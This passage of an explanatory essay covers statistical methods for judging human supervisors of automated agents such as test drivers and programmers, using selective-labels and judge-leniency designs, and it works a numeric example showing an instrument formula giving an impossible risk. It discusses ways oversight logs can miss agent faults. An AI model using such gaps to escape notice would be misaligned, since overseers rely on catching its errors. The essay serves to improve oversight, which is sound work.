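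Several people could also take a version of the pedal test for drivers, watching the same episodes and pressing when they would step in. If they see the same trouble and differ only in their thresholds, a stricter person will press in every episode where a more tolerant one does. Any exception means they perceived the episode differently. An exception doesn't prove that one of them is more skilled, since Chan and colleagues point out that equally skilled people can make independent errors.

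The table shows what each design can recover.

| Design | Comparable intervention rates | Missed faults | Total faults | Skill separate from threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log | No | No | No | No |
| Random assignment | Yes | No | No | No |
| Random assignment, with outcomes recorded after non-intervention | Yes | Yes | Within limits | Partly |
| Several people watch the same episodes, outcomes unknown | Yes | No | No | Only whether they rank episodes alike |
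| Several people watch the same episodes, all of which run to the end | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the signal detection model holds |

Letting every episode run to the end is safe only in a simulator or an isolated computer environment, but a company could use the results to interpret its supervisors' live records.

Varying what supervisors see would also be informative. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyses an experiment in which a judge saw a computer's risk score in only some cases. The judge went against the score's recommendations in just over 30% of cases. The experiment included no cases decided by the score alone, which made the score especially hard to evaluate. A company testing a new warning display should therefore also simulate some drives with no supervisor.

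### Assumptions that give exact answers

A range of 10 to 42 faults is wide, and recent theory examines what it would take to replace such ranges with a single number. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, treat the identity of the decision-maker as an instrument, meaning something that affects the decision but is unrelated to the case's hidden risk. If Z is the decision-maker, D is 1 for release, Y is 1 for a bad outcome and X is everything on record, their formula for the risk is

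Cov(DY, Z | X) / Cov(D, Z | X).

With two judges, this is the difference in observed bad outcomes divided by the difference in release rates. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90% of a group of similar defendants, and 18% of the whole group go free and then miss court. For a strict judge, the figures are 70% and 10%. The formula gives a risk of (18 − 10) / (90 − 70), or 40%.

But 40% is impossible. The risk is at least 18%, and even if everyone jailed by the lenient judge would have missed court, it would be only 18% + 10% = 28%. The formula goes wrong because it assumes that the people on whom the judges disagree are typical of everyone, when in this example they are riskier. It is correct only if the choice of judge matters no more for risky defendants than for safe ones who look the same on record. Chen and colleagues consider such assumptions too strong and derive the tightest possible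 limits for when they fail.

Supervisors would probably violate the assumption too. Most will let a smooth stretch of driving continue and stop an obvious disaster, so they disagree mainly about ambiguous episodes, which have atypical risk.

In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) ask how accurate an algorithm can be while treating two groups fairly when some outcomes are missing. For certain measures of accuracy and fairness, they find the range of possible answers without assuming anything about why outcomes are missing. An exact answer requires outcomes to be missing at random, meaning that among cases with the same recorded features, those with a known outcome are no riskier or safer than the rest. An intervention log fails this condition if the driver reacted to something the sensors didn't capture.

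The exact answer also requires every kind of case to have a reasonable chance of a recorded outcome. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that this is rarely realistic, because experts block some cases every time. If every test driver brakes when a child steps off the kerb, the logs will never show what the car would have done. The paper suggests treating the experts' judgement as the true answer in such cases, assuming that experts who consistently agree are right. That assumption seems safe in the child's case, but less safe for the Munich test van, where several drivers might all have braked for objects that the software was handling correctly.

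A more modest approach assumes equal skill only within groups. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) examines a version in which judges with the same observed characteristics, such as race and political party, are equally skilled, but skill may differ between groups. A fleet operator could group drivers by training and experience, then check whether drivers who intervene more also have more misses within any group.

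### Where supervised agents differ from patients and defendants

A radiologist's reading of one X-ray doesn't affect the next case, but a supervisor's intervention can change what an agent faces later. If a driver takes over for a difficult junction, the car isn't tested on it, and a programmer who corrects an early mistake may prevent five later ones. After the first intervention, two supervisors are therefore no longer watching comparable events, even if their sessions were assigned at random. One solution is to compare supervisors only up to the first intervention in each session, though this discards much of the data. Another is to compare results for whole sessions, which shows how well a person and an agent work together but not how often the agent would have failed alone.

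Supervisors can also affect outcomes without intervening. The instrument method assumes that the decision-maker affects the outcome only through the decision. That is reasonable for a radiologist reading an X-ray, but a programmer also writes the instructions that the agent follows, and clear instructions prevent faults. To isolate differences in supervision, a company would have to start every programmer's sessions from the same instructions.

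The main radiologist model treats each person's skill and preference as fixed, but drivers in simulators changed their thresholds within a few drives. If supervisors relax with the better of two agents, they will miss a larger share of its faults, and a comparison of misses will make it look worse than it is. Warnings and other aids add to the difficulty. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), which simulates judges using a risk score, notes that when a judge agrees with the score, nobody knows what the judge would have decided without it. Likewise, if a driver takes over just after the car sounds an alarm, nobody can tell from the log whether the driver had already noticed the danger.

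Serious outcomes are also much rarer than missed pneumonia. The radiologists read about 1,460 X-rays each, so one with a miss rate of 1% would have missed about 15 cases. Waymo listed 18 actual contacts in more than 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix. If 20 supervisors had shared those miles equally, they would have averaged less than one contact each, far too few to compare their skill. A company could count milder faults instead, such as rolled stop signs or late braking. These occur often enough to compare supervisors, but those who are best at catching them may not be the best at preventing a crash.
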